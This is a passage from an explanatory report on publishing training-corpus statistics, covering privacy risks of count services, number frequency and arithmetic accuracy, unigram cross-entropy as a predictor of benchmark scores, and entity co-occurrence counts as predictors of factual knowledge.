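A search service can have the same weakness even if it returns only counts. Someone who knew the opening words of a private letter could request the count for those words followed by each possible next word, keep the one with a count above zero, and repeat until the letter ended. Releasing the index itself would be worse, because an infini-gram index includes a complete copy of the tokenized text, and a program can reconstruct the original text from an FM-index. Ai2's corpora are already public, though Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace may make personal details and copyrighted passages easier to find. Releasing an index of an archive like Genios would effectively release the articles.

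A complete list of single words would also expose contact details. Elazar and colleagues estimate that RedPajama contains 35.2 million email addresses and 70.2 million phone numbers.

Magnusson and colleagues also think that counts are less sensitive than the text they come from, but that counts for long, rare sequences can reveal fragments of it. They recommend that anyone releasing such counts take the same care as with other statistics derived from the text.

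### What a minimum count protects and hides

Leaving out everything below a minimum count removes most of these fragments, but it doesn't reliably protect privacy, because a single source can repeat a fragment many times and many sites can copy the same text. If someone's phone number appears under each of their 500 forum posts, it passes a minimum of 40. So does every sentence of a newspaper article that 100 websites have copied.

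A safer rule would be to remove duplicates and then include only words that appear in a minimum number of different documents or, better still, different websites. Sharoff's program already has a setting for this, and in his example a word must occur in at least five documents. He uses it to make the list more reliable, not to protect anyone.

Even a strict minimum would not stop someone from comparing two versions of a table. Suppose a developer publishes word counts, deletes one person's documents, and publishes new counts. If the count for "chemotherapy" has fallen from 80,012 to 80,000, the deleted documents must have contained the word 12 times. Rounding the counts to the nearest thousand would usually hide this. The problem hardly arises when a developer publishes counts from before and after a large filtering step, like the one that removed millions of pages from C4, because each difference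 combines so many pages.

Setting a minimum count removes most of the vocabulary. If a large corpus followed Zipf's law exactly, and its most common word occurred C times, the words up to rank C would occur at least once, but only those up to rank C/40 would occur at least 40 times. A minimum of 40 would therefore keep one word in 40, or 2.5% of the vocabulary.

Many of the words that a minimum count removes are misspellings or product codes, but some are names of small places, dialect words and words from languages that are rare in the corpus. The minimum therefore hides some of the gaps that Zhou and colleagues wanted published frequencies to reveal. If a village is missing from the table, a reader can't tell whether the corpus mentions it 39 times or never.

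Developers could avoid much of this loss by exempting names that are already public. They could take a list of all countries, languages, towns and recognised diseases and publish the count for each, including the zeros. A village's existence is already public, so a low count for its name would reveal very little about any person or document.

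## Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Each whole number below 100 occurs millions of times in a large corpus, so it would pass almost any minimum count. The best-known argument for consulting training counts also concerns these numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that language models were much better at arithmetic when the numbers were common in their training text. They concluded that nobody can interpret a model's score on a reasoning test without information about that text. The models they tested date from 2021 and were poor at two-digit multiplication.

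### Measuring the gap

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on The Pile, so the researchers could count the numbers in it. They counted whole numbers of fewer than seven digits. They split the text only at spaces, so they probably missed numbers followed by a comma, such as "24,". They also counted how often a number appears within five words of another number or of a unit such as "hours".

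A typical question was "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50, which gave 5,000 multiplication questions and 5,000 addition questions. In a harder version, the symbol "#" replaced "times" or "plus", and the model had to work out the operation from solved examples in the prompt. Seven other tests involved converting units of time, such as hours to minutes. The prompts contained up to 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

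To measure the effect of frequency, they calculated the model's average accuracy for each first number and ranked the numbers by their counts. The performance gap is the difference in accuracy between the two ends of this ranking:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

There were about 100 first numbers, so each tenth of them contains about ten. If a model answered 90% of the questions correctly for the ten most frequent numbers and 30% for the ten least frequent, the gap would be 60 percentage points.

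The table shows some of the results for GPT-J. For the time conversions, the ranking is based on how often a number occurs near the unit.

| Task | Accuracy with 2 examples | Gap (points) | Accuracy with 16 examples | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Multiplication written with "#" | 3.1% | 14.1 | 11.0% | 39.6 |
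| Addition written with "#" | 7.8% | 18.1 | 26.2% | 38.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5% | 62.5 | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 | 100% | 0 |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the products right for the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the least frequent. The gap was 89.9 points when the researchers ranked the questions by how often the first number occurs near the correct answer. One would expect this if the model had memorised some products.

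On many of the tasks, the gap grew as the prompt included more examples. Razeghi and colleagues take this as a further sign that the model relied on patterns in its training text, but some of the growth was unavoidable. When GPT-J's accuracy was 3.1%, the gap could not have exceeded 31 points even if every correct answer had involved the most frequent numbers. It could reach 39.6 points only after accuracy had risen.

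*Pythia* (2023) repeated the test on models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order, counting how often each number had appeared by each stage of training. Models with fewer than a billion parameters multiplied badly whether the numbers were frequent or rare. In the larger models, the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers widened as training went on, possibly because models learn to multiply frequent numbers first and these finished training before they had learned the others.

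### Does a gap show that a model isn't reasoning?

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, however often each number occurs in its training text. GPT-J did not, which suggests that it lacked a general method. They say that equal accuracy on common and rare numbers may be necessary for claiming that a model reasons, but is probably not sufficient.

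A small gap between a model's accuracy on common and rare numbers doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic. In the paper's own results, GPT-J had a gap of zero on hours-to-minutes questions when the prompt contained no examples, but it answered only 1% of them correctly. A model that fails on nearly everything has almost no gap, so the gap is meaningful only alongside the accuracy.

It is less clear that a zero gap is necessary, because common numbers also tend to be easier. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small and round numbers are especially common in training text. The most frequent numbers below 100 therefore probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Even someone who knows long multiplication will make more mistakes on 78 × 46 than on 10 × 46.

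Later studies found large effects of difficulty without using training counts. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, including every product of two numbers below 100. Problems without carries, such as 40 × 22, were easier than problems with several, such as 99 × 55. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. This product is 8 for 40 × 20 and 16 for 43 × 27.

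Difficulty alone could create a gap. Suppose a model uses the right method but makes a mistake on 10% of carries. It will always be right when there are no carries and right 0.9³ = 73% of the time when there are three. If frequent numbers appeared only in problems with no carries, and rare numbers only in problems with three, the gap would be 27 points even though frequency had no effect. This is larger than GPT-J's gap in addition. To produce GPT-J's gap in multiplication this way, the model would have to get 39% of carries wrong.

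Difficulty doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for the less frequent 23. Yet 24 should be slightly harder, because multiplying by 4 produces a carry for seven of the ten digits, and multiplying by 3 does so for six. Converting decades to years is equally easy for every number, since it only requires adding a zero, but GPT-J had a gap of 38.8 points on this task with two examples, and the gap disappeared only with eight. Frequency, or something closely associated with it, probably mattered.

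Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not claiming frequency caused the differences, and that they may not have ruled out other explanations. They add that even their "rare" numbers occur on the order of millions of times in The Pile, because they chose all the numbers from the 200 most frequent. "23" therefore appeared very often in GPT-J's training data. Calculations with 23 may have been rare there, but a plain count can't show this, because it also includes dates, prices and page numbers.

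A gap also does not mean that a model only recalls answers. When Qwen3.5-2B, one of the models in Bolton and colleagues' study, gave a wrong answer, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This pattern is hard to explain if the model simply looked up memorised products. The study's Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern, but Bolton and colleagues cite earlier evidence that GPT-J itself represents numbers with periodic functions that are useful for calculation. GPT-J may have combined partial calculation with memory, and both could work better for common numbers.

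### Changing how common a sum looks without changing the sum

A cleaner test keeps the calculation the same and writes it in less common digits. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 336 calculations, written in the usual digits 0 to 9 and in 20 other numeral scripts. In samples from four open corpora, the usual digits made up 72.4% of all digits on average, Devanagari digits 9.1% and Tamil digits 0.1%. Average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% in the other scripts, depending on the model.

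The models could usually read these numerals, converting them correctly to the usual digits 77% to 92% of the time on average. Their arithmetic improved most when the prompt included a table matching the two sets of digits. They could evidently do the calculations but often failed to do them with unfamiliar numerals. Part of the drop in accuracy came from tokenization, since accuracy was lower for scripts that take more tokens per digit.

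Reddy and colleagues also varied the punctuation of ordinary numbers. The models did worse with the style common in continental Europe, as in 922.436,38, than with a style that uses apostrophes, as in 922'436,38, even though the first made up 6.6% of the formatted numbers in the corpora and the second only 2.1%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the strings with digits separated by full stops are internet addresses rather than quantities. A table that counted addresses and quantities together would exaggerate how often the model had seen quantities written in this style.

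*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in models that convert text into vectors for uses such as search. However, it inferred each number's frequency from the length of its vector instead of counting occurrences.

The size of the numbers can also distort conclusions about reasoning. A benchmark called GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in school maths problems, and its creators took the resulting drop in scores as evidence that models do not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the significance in half of the eight. Their measure adds up the logarithms of the numbers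 in a problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A problem with the numbers 5 and 40 scores 2.3, and one with 50 and 400 scores 4.3. The researchers give two reasons to expect larger numbers to cause errors: they have more digits, and they are rarer in training text. The score combines both effects, and separating them would require counts of how often each number appears in that text.

### Frequency effects in reasoning models

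AI systems are now far better at mathematics than GPT-J was. They have won medals in international competitions and settled some of Paul Erdős's conjectures. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Their arithmetic has improved too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models correctly answered more than half of the multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits, though every model failed at 15 digits.

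No published study seems to have repeated the number-count test on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering, on tasks such as decoding a simple cipher. The model's accuracy was 92% when the decoded message was highly probable text and 47% when it was very improbable, although the decoding method was the same.

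They also compared common tasks with rarer versions of them, such as sorting words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order. Unlike older models, o1 did about equally well on both at first. When the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better at the common version. The first test may therefore have been too easy to show a difference.

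Accuracy can also hide an effect of frequency. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it scored 100%. It scored 99.9% when it used the second letters, which is a much rarer task, but it used far more tokens. The accuracy gap that Razeghi and colleagues measure would be almost zero here.

These results concern the probability of the answer and how common the task is, whereas Razeghi and colleagues mainly counted the numbers in the question. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which the o1 tests were based on, found that the probability of the input generally mattered less than the probability of the output. So o1's results make it plausible that number frequency still affects reasoning models, but they don't show that it does.

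Frequency can't explain much about arithmetic with long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding random numbers of up to 100 digits. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ different 20-digit numbers, so even a corpus of 30 trillion words could include fewer than one in a million of them. Nearly all of them have a count of zero, so they can't be divided into frequent and rare ones. Yet models add many such numbers correctly, so they must have some method that works for numbers that weren't in their training data.

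That method is unreliable for reasons that have little to do with how often a number occurs. The models often lined up the two numbers incorrectly or made carrying errors in borderline columns, where the digits added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error explained 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For several models, Bie and colleagues could approximate the carrying errors by assuming that each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability p. The chance of getting all n right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate and 15 borderline columns, the model would be right about 74% of the time.

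GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits. Most of these errors disappeared when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code.

AI systems can now produce new mathematical proofs and still add long numbers incorrectly, so arithmetic mistakes are poor evidence that a model cannot reason. A gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers would also be poor evidence of that, but it would be a good reason to doubt that the model multiplies reliably.

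### What an evaluator could do with a table of number counts

With a table of counts for the numbers up to 999, an evaluator could compare numbers that are similarly difficult but differ in frequency. For multiplication, the common and rare numbers should be matched on digits, zeros and carries. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) does something similar for grammar, using sentence pairs with controlled word frequencies, but its frequencies come from a general word list rather than the models' training text.

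Another option is to include frequency and difficulty in the same statistical model:

log [ P(correct) / P(wrong) ] = a + b · log(count) + c · carries + d · digits

If b is still clearly positive, frequent numbers have an advantage that carries and length do not explain. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for questions such as which of two countries is larger. They found that models' preference for the more frequent name weakens during training but never quite disappears.

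Evaluators can already do this for some open models without a table. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses a free public infini-gram index of the OLMo 2 pretraining corpus. The index leaves out the short final stage of pretraining, so its counts may be too low. A count of zero also needs checking, because the service returns nothing when it is down.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to estimate word frequencies from other sources. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes giving models more common wordings of the same request, but relies on online resources to estimate how common a wording is. A developer could remove the guesswork about numbers by publishing a thousand-row table of their frequencies, which would contain no personal information. The table would be more useful if it also counted short phrases such as "23 times",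 which are more likely than a bare "23" to come from calculations. It should also cover post-training, because the maths problems used there may change the counts that matter most.

For the strongest models, such a table would probably reveal little. If a model gets nearly all two-digit products right, its accuracy can't differ much between common and rare numbers, and the numbers in harder problems are mostly too long to have useful counts. The table would be more informative about small models that answer without tools. Qwen3.5-2B got about a third of the products of one- and two-digit numbers wrong in Bolton and colleagues' tests, and without its training counts nobody can tell how many of those errors are due to rare numbers and how many to difficult multiplication.

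## Benchmark scores and the word distribution of a corpus

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared all the words in a corpus with all the words in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In that comparison, models usually scored higher if the proportions of words in their training text were closer to those in the benchmark. This is the strongest recent evidence that plain word counts carry information about a model's performance, but most of it comes from small base models.

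### Unigram cross-entropy

The study's measure, unigram cross-entropy (UCE), compares two lists of word frequencies:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark's text, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum covers every word in the benchmark. The result is in bits, and a lower value means a closer match.

Suppose a benchmark contains only two words, each making up half of its text.

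| | Frequency of first word | Frequency of second word | Total | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 8.30 bits |
| Corpus B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 7.97 bits |

For corpus A, the calculation is 0.5 × 6.64 + 0.5 × 9.97 = 8.30. Corpus B matches the benchmark better, even though the two words combined are rarer in it. The first word gives A an advantage of 0.66 bits, but the second gives B an advantage of 1 bit. This is because the logarithm depends on ratios, and the second word is four times as common in B as in A.

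A word with a count of zero would make the UCE infinite, so Kim and colleagues set its count to one. They split text at spaces, remove punctuation and keep capitals. UCE values are comparable only between corpora on the same benchmark, because a benchmark with a more varied vocabulary tends to have a higher UCE for every corpus.

### Four corpora and ten benchmarks

Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch with about 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. At each size, they used the same settings and the same amount of text for every corpus. The corpora were C4, OpenWebText, a filtered web corpus called DCLM, and FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. OpenWebText was large enough only for the smallest models.

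Most of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. This is one reason to expect word frequencies to affect the scores, since a model tends to assign low probabilities to words that were rare in its training text. The table shows the UCE and the accuracy of the largest models on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
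|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
| SciQ (science) | 11.47 bits, 90.8% | 11.86 bits, 89.7% | 12.03 bits, 83.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

At this size, on each of the ten benchmarks, corpora with a lower UCE for that benchmark had better scores. The general quality of the corpora can't explain this, because each of the three came first on at least two benchmarks. But the ten benchmarks produced only three different rankings, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be. The scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were all close to the 25% expected from guessing.

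The paper reports that the relationship holds on every benchmark, but its results include a small exception. OpenWebText had a slightly lower UCE than C4 on SWAG, but among the smallest models, the one trained on OpenWebText scored about one point worse.

UCE is also much better at predicting which corpus will score highest than at predicting the size of the gap. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differed by 0.35 bits in UCE and 3.5 percentage points on ARC-Easy, while DCLM and C4 differed by only 0.10 bits but 9.4 points.

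A list of words without counts would have been useless here, because every corpus contained nearly all the words in every benchmark. How the counts are compared also matters. UCE ranked the three larger corpora correctly on all nine benchmarks scored by accuracy, while a version based on word pairs did so on seven. TF-IDF, a measure from search engines that gives more weight to words found in few documents, ranked them correctly on only one.

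### Selecting documents by their words

The four corpora differ in subject and style as well as in word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also changed the word match within a single corpus. For each document, they calculated how the UCE would change if they removed it:

ΔH = UCE without the document − UCE with the document

They used the combined text of seven benchmarks as the target and discarded the documents with the lowest values, which worsen the match most. They kept between 20% and 80% of the documents and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. These are the results for DCLM.

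| Documents kept | UCE for the seven targeted benchmarks | Accuracy on those seven | Accuracy on four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 bits | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| 80% | 10.93 bits | 61.0% | 46.0% |
| 60% | 10.87 bits | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 10.84 bits | 62.2% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 10.80 bits | 62.5% | 46.2% |

On DCLM, accuracy on the targeted benchmarks rose steadily as UCE fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit, while the other four benchmarks showed no clear trend. On FineWeb-Edu, the gain was about 8 points per bit. The method is unlikely to produce a 14-point gain, though, because it lowered the UCE of DCLM by only 0.27 bits in total, for a gain of 3.6 points. Even keeping 5% of the documents would have lowered it by only 0.31 bits.

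The effect is less specific to the targeted benchmarks than it appears in the table. In another experiment, with models of 3.33 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues selected documents to match three of the other benchmarks. On DCLM, this raised accuracy on those three from 58.4% to 59.6% and lowered it on the original seven from 63.0% to 61.3%. But the documents selected for the original seven raised accuracy on the new three almost as much, to 59.4%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from selecting text that helps on benchmarks of this kind in general.

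Benchmark scores also depend on more than how well the selected words match. Kim and colleagues tried two other selection methods on DCLM, DSIR and BETR, each of which lowered the UCE by only about 0.09 bits. DSIR compares words and word pairs, while BETR, from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), selects documents whose embeddings are close to those of benchmark questions. The 1.34-billion-parameter models scored 59.9% with DSIR and 63.0% with BETR, although the two selections had about the same UCE. This difference of about three points is nearly as large as the entire gain from selecting by words. Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's weaker result to its preference for short documents.

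### Checking for copied questions

If a corpus contained copies of the test questions, both its word match and its models' scores would improve. Developers often check for this with 13-grams. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduced an open training corpus, describes the steps:

1. Convert the benchmark text to lower case and remove very common words.
2. List every 13-gram, leaving out standard exam instructions and similar boilerplate.
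3. Remove any 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's practice questions, so that the list contains only sequences specific to the test.
4. Search the training documents for the remaining sequences.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar check on up to a million documents from each corpus, but kept capitals and common words. For nine of the 12 benchmarks in their experiments, fewer than 0.3% of the questions had a match in any sample. The highest figure was 11.25%, for the reading test BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu. BoolQ gives the model a passage to read, so a match with the passage wouldn't reveal the answer.

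They then removed every matching document from DCLM (0.13% of the total), selected documents again and trained new models. The advantage over a random selection fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on copied text, at least not on copies this check can find.

Kim and colleagues go further and say that a model trained without such overlap "cannot have memorized the items". That is too strong, because n-gram checks miss reworded questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a new family of open models, acknowledges this limitation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training data for documents with the same meaning as a test question. It found such documents for the programming benchmark MBPP in every training dataset it examined, and standard checks removed few of the confirmed duplicates.

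Selecting text by its words could favour paraphrases of benchmark questions, since they share much of the questions' vocabulary. But these paraphrases make up a very small part of a corpus, so they are unlikely to explain a gain on all seven targeted benchmarks.

### Where the measure failed

Kim and colleagues also tried UCE on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English, where they did not expect it to work. It didn't rank the results correctly on any of them.

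The failure is clearest on grammar. In BLiMP, a model has to prefer a correct sentence, such as "Victoria finds this book", to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "Victoria finds these book". DCLM had the lowest UCE, but the model trained on it scored 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu.

*FreqBLiMP* replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in BLiMP with words that were typically more than a hundred times rarer. Seven base models assigned the new sentences much lower probabilities, but their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, because the rare words usually lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair. Accuracy fell most when the answer depended on knowing how a particular word is used, such as whether a verb can be passive. Since word frequency had such a small effect on accuracy, DCLM's deficit of almost 20 points probably has some other cause.

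The other two failures are less informative. On the arithmetic test, MathQA, all the models scored between 22% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so there was little difference in ability for UCE to predict. These scores do not contradict the earlier finding that GPT-J did better with frequent numbers. The non-English test compared scores across five languages, each with different text, but Kim and colleagues say that UCE values are not comparable between benchmarks.

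A bigger limitation for anyone interested in current AI systems is that Kim and colleagues did not study whether the effect persists after post-training. Assistants also usually write out their answers, whereas these models only assigned probabilities to the options.

### The words in individual questions

UCE gives each corpus a single value for a whole benchmark. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, instead examined individual test items and found that the popularity of an item's words correlates with how well models perform. As Kim and colleagues point out, this kind of study uses existing models, so it is hard to separate the influence of the corpus from that of the training method. Questions with rare words may also be about harder subjects, just as rare numbers can be harder to multiply.

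Rewording questions without changing their meaning would help to separate these explanations, and Kim and colleagues suggest doing this next. Lu and colleagues report that more common wordings of the same prompts improved accuracy, but they used estimated frequencies, so their result does not show how much the actual training counts matter.

### What an outsider could compute from a word table

With a published table of single-word counts, anyone could calculate a corpus's UCE for any public benchmark. They would count the words in the benchmark, look up each word's share of the corpus and apply the formula. They could also see which words account for a difference between two corpora, as in the two-word example. The same calculation works for other text, so a hospital could compare several corpora with its own discharge letters, although nobody has shown that the result would predict how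 well a model handles the letters.

The table would not need to be complete. Kim and colleagues got the same UCE from 1% of DCLM as from 5%, to within 0.01 bits. A minimum count that leaves out rare words, such as the names of small villages, would also hardly affect this calculation. A word that occurs 40 times in the full corpus would occur about twice in a 5% sample, and the words missing from such a sample of DCLM made up less than 0.03% of the text of the seven targeted benchmarks.

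Consistent counting rules matter more. Ignoring capitals lowered the UCE of DCLM by about 0.32 bits, twice the difference between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. If one developer kept capitals and another ignored them, a reader could easily rank their corpora in the wrong order.

It is also safer to calculate the UCE for each benchmark separately, because HellaSwag and SWAG contribute 84% of the words in the combined text of the seven targeted benchmarks. This may be why unfiltered DCLM and a filtered version of FineWeb-Edu had almost the same combined UCE, about 11.07 bits, but differed by 2.2 points in average accuracy.

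Even a carefully calculated UCE would not predict a model's score. The smallest model trained on C4 got 45.2% on ARC-Easy, and the largest, which also trained on seven times as much text, got 60.8%, although the UCE was 11.65 bits for both. Two companies' models differ in size, training time and post-training, so a difference of a few tenths of a bit between their corpora would be a poor guide to which model is better. The measure is more useful for choosing between corpora for the same training run.

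Word tables also have at least one use after training. Some systems save time by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. Kim and colleagues trained three specialised drafters, for mathematics, code and science, and sent each prompt to the drafter whose training text had the lowest UCE for that prompt. This made the system 55.3% faster on average than the large model alone, compared with 50.0% for a single general drafter.

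### Tuning a corpus to a benchmark

A developer could also use word counts to make a model look better than it is. It would count the words in the benchmarks on which it plans to report scores, then keep the training documents whose word frequencies match best. The training data would not need to contain the answers or any copied questions, so the kind of overlap report that Zhang and colleagues proposed could show no overlap. The higher scores would be real, but they would exaggerate the model's ability on other tasks.

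Developers already do something similar without word tables. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* observes that researchers typically choose data, train a model, check its benchmark scores and adjust their choice. The paper's method, BETR, targets benchmarks deliberately, using their training questions. Its models matched strong alternatives with 35% to 55% of the computing power, "but at the cost of broader capabilities". When its developers instead targeted 39 other benchmarks, the models remained competitive on the original ones, so choosing varied targets reduces the problem. The more recent *OPUS* (2026) steers data selection throughout training towards a sample of documents that resemble a benchmark.

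Improving scores on targeted benchmarks can greatly lower scores on others. In Kim and colleagues' tests on DCLM, BETR raised the smaller model's average on the targeted benchmarks by about 4 points. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 43.0% on LAMBADA, an untargeted benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage.

Selecting text by its words could also save computing power. Kim and colleagues tried it on a 30-billion-parameter model, filtering the web pages used in its second stage of training. After 200 billion tokens, the model scored 74.3% on MMLU, compared with 75.6% for a version trained on about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. But they reported no run on 200 billion unfiltered tokens, so it isn't clear how much the filter contributed.

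Publishing a word table would not make this kind of tuning much easier, because a developer can already count the words in its own corpus, but it could make tuning more tempting if customers began to treat a low UCE as a sign of quality. A rival could also use a successful model's table as a target for its own data.

Word counts from before and after document selection would help readers detect the tuning, as they would have revealed the effect of C4's banned-word filter. When Kim and colleagues kept the best-matching 20% of DCLM, the UCE fell by 0.27 bits for the seven targeted benchmarks and rose by 0.02 for the four others. A reader who saw a similar gap between the benchmarks a company advertises and comparable ones it doesn't mention would have good reason to ask how the company chose its data.

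## Facts, co-occurrence counts and internal representations

A fact such as Dante's birth in Florence links two names, and a model mostly learns it from text that mentions both. Separate counts for each name give only an upper limit on the amount of such text. If 2,000 documents mention Dante and 50,000 mention Florence, anywhere from zero to 2,000 could mention both. Co-occurrence counts therefore usually predict what a model knows better than the single-word counts in a frequency list.

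### Counting the documents relevant to a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to quiz questions with the number of relevant documents in their training text. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

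They found these documents by entity linking, in which a program identifies the person, place or thing a name refers to. Such a program can match "Dante" and "Alighieri" to the same person and distinguish the country Chad from men named Chad. It stores a list of documents for each entity. If Dante is in documents 3, 8 and 20, and Florence is in documents 3, 5, 8 and 31, then documents 3 and 8 are relevant. The program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

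A document can mention both names without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information and 40% contained none.

Even this rough measure was closely related to accuracy. BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA benchmark questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000, an average gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

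Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human annotators' accuracy on another benchmark, Natural Questions, and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so the comparison shows only that the questions weren't confusing and the passages weren't hard to read. When models were given the right passage, they showed the same pattern. The counts therefore matter much less for an assistant that can look facts up, if its search finds a good source.

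Model size also affects what a count is worth. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public catalogue, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler linear formula, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher, while a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. However, S is only a proxy for a training count, and a topic with more publications also gives a model more real references to name.

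### Removing the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the relevant documents caused the higher accuracy. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in C4 (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group and deleted all the documents relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on what was left.

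The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so the deletion made little difference there. This is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the drop.

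The experiment doesn't show that pairs of names matter more than single names, because deleting a document about Dante and Florence lowers the count for each name as well as for the pair. A separate comparison gives better evidence. Across all questions, accuracy was correlated with the count for the question's subject and with the count for the answer, but neither correlation remained among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This is probably because famous people and places appear alongside more names of every kind, so a single name's count is useful mainly as a rough guide to the co-occurrence count.

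In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with more careful counts. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia and identified which entities each passage mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of how well known something is.

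Even a careful co-occurrence count left a lot unexplained. During training, the largest model learned about 8% of the facts whose two entities shared only 1 to 10 passages, and it forgot about 5% of the facts whose entities shared more than 1,000. Some of that forgetting is expected, since a model can only forget facts it has learned. How the text refers to the entities may also matter. For the most frequent facts, the model was more often right when a larger share of the passages named both entities explicitly instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president".

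### A formula for capitals

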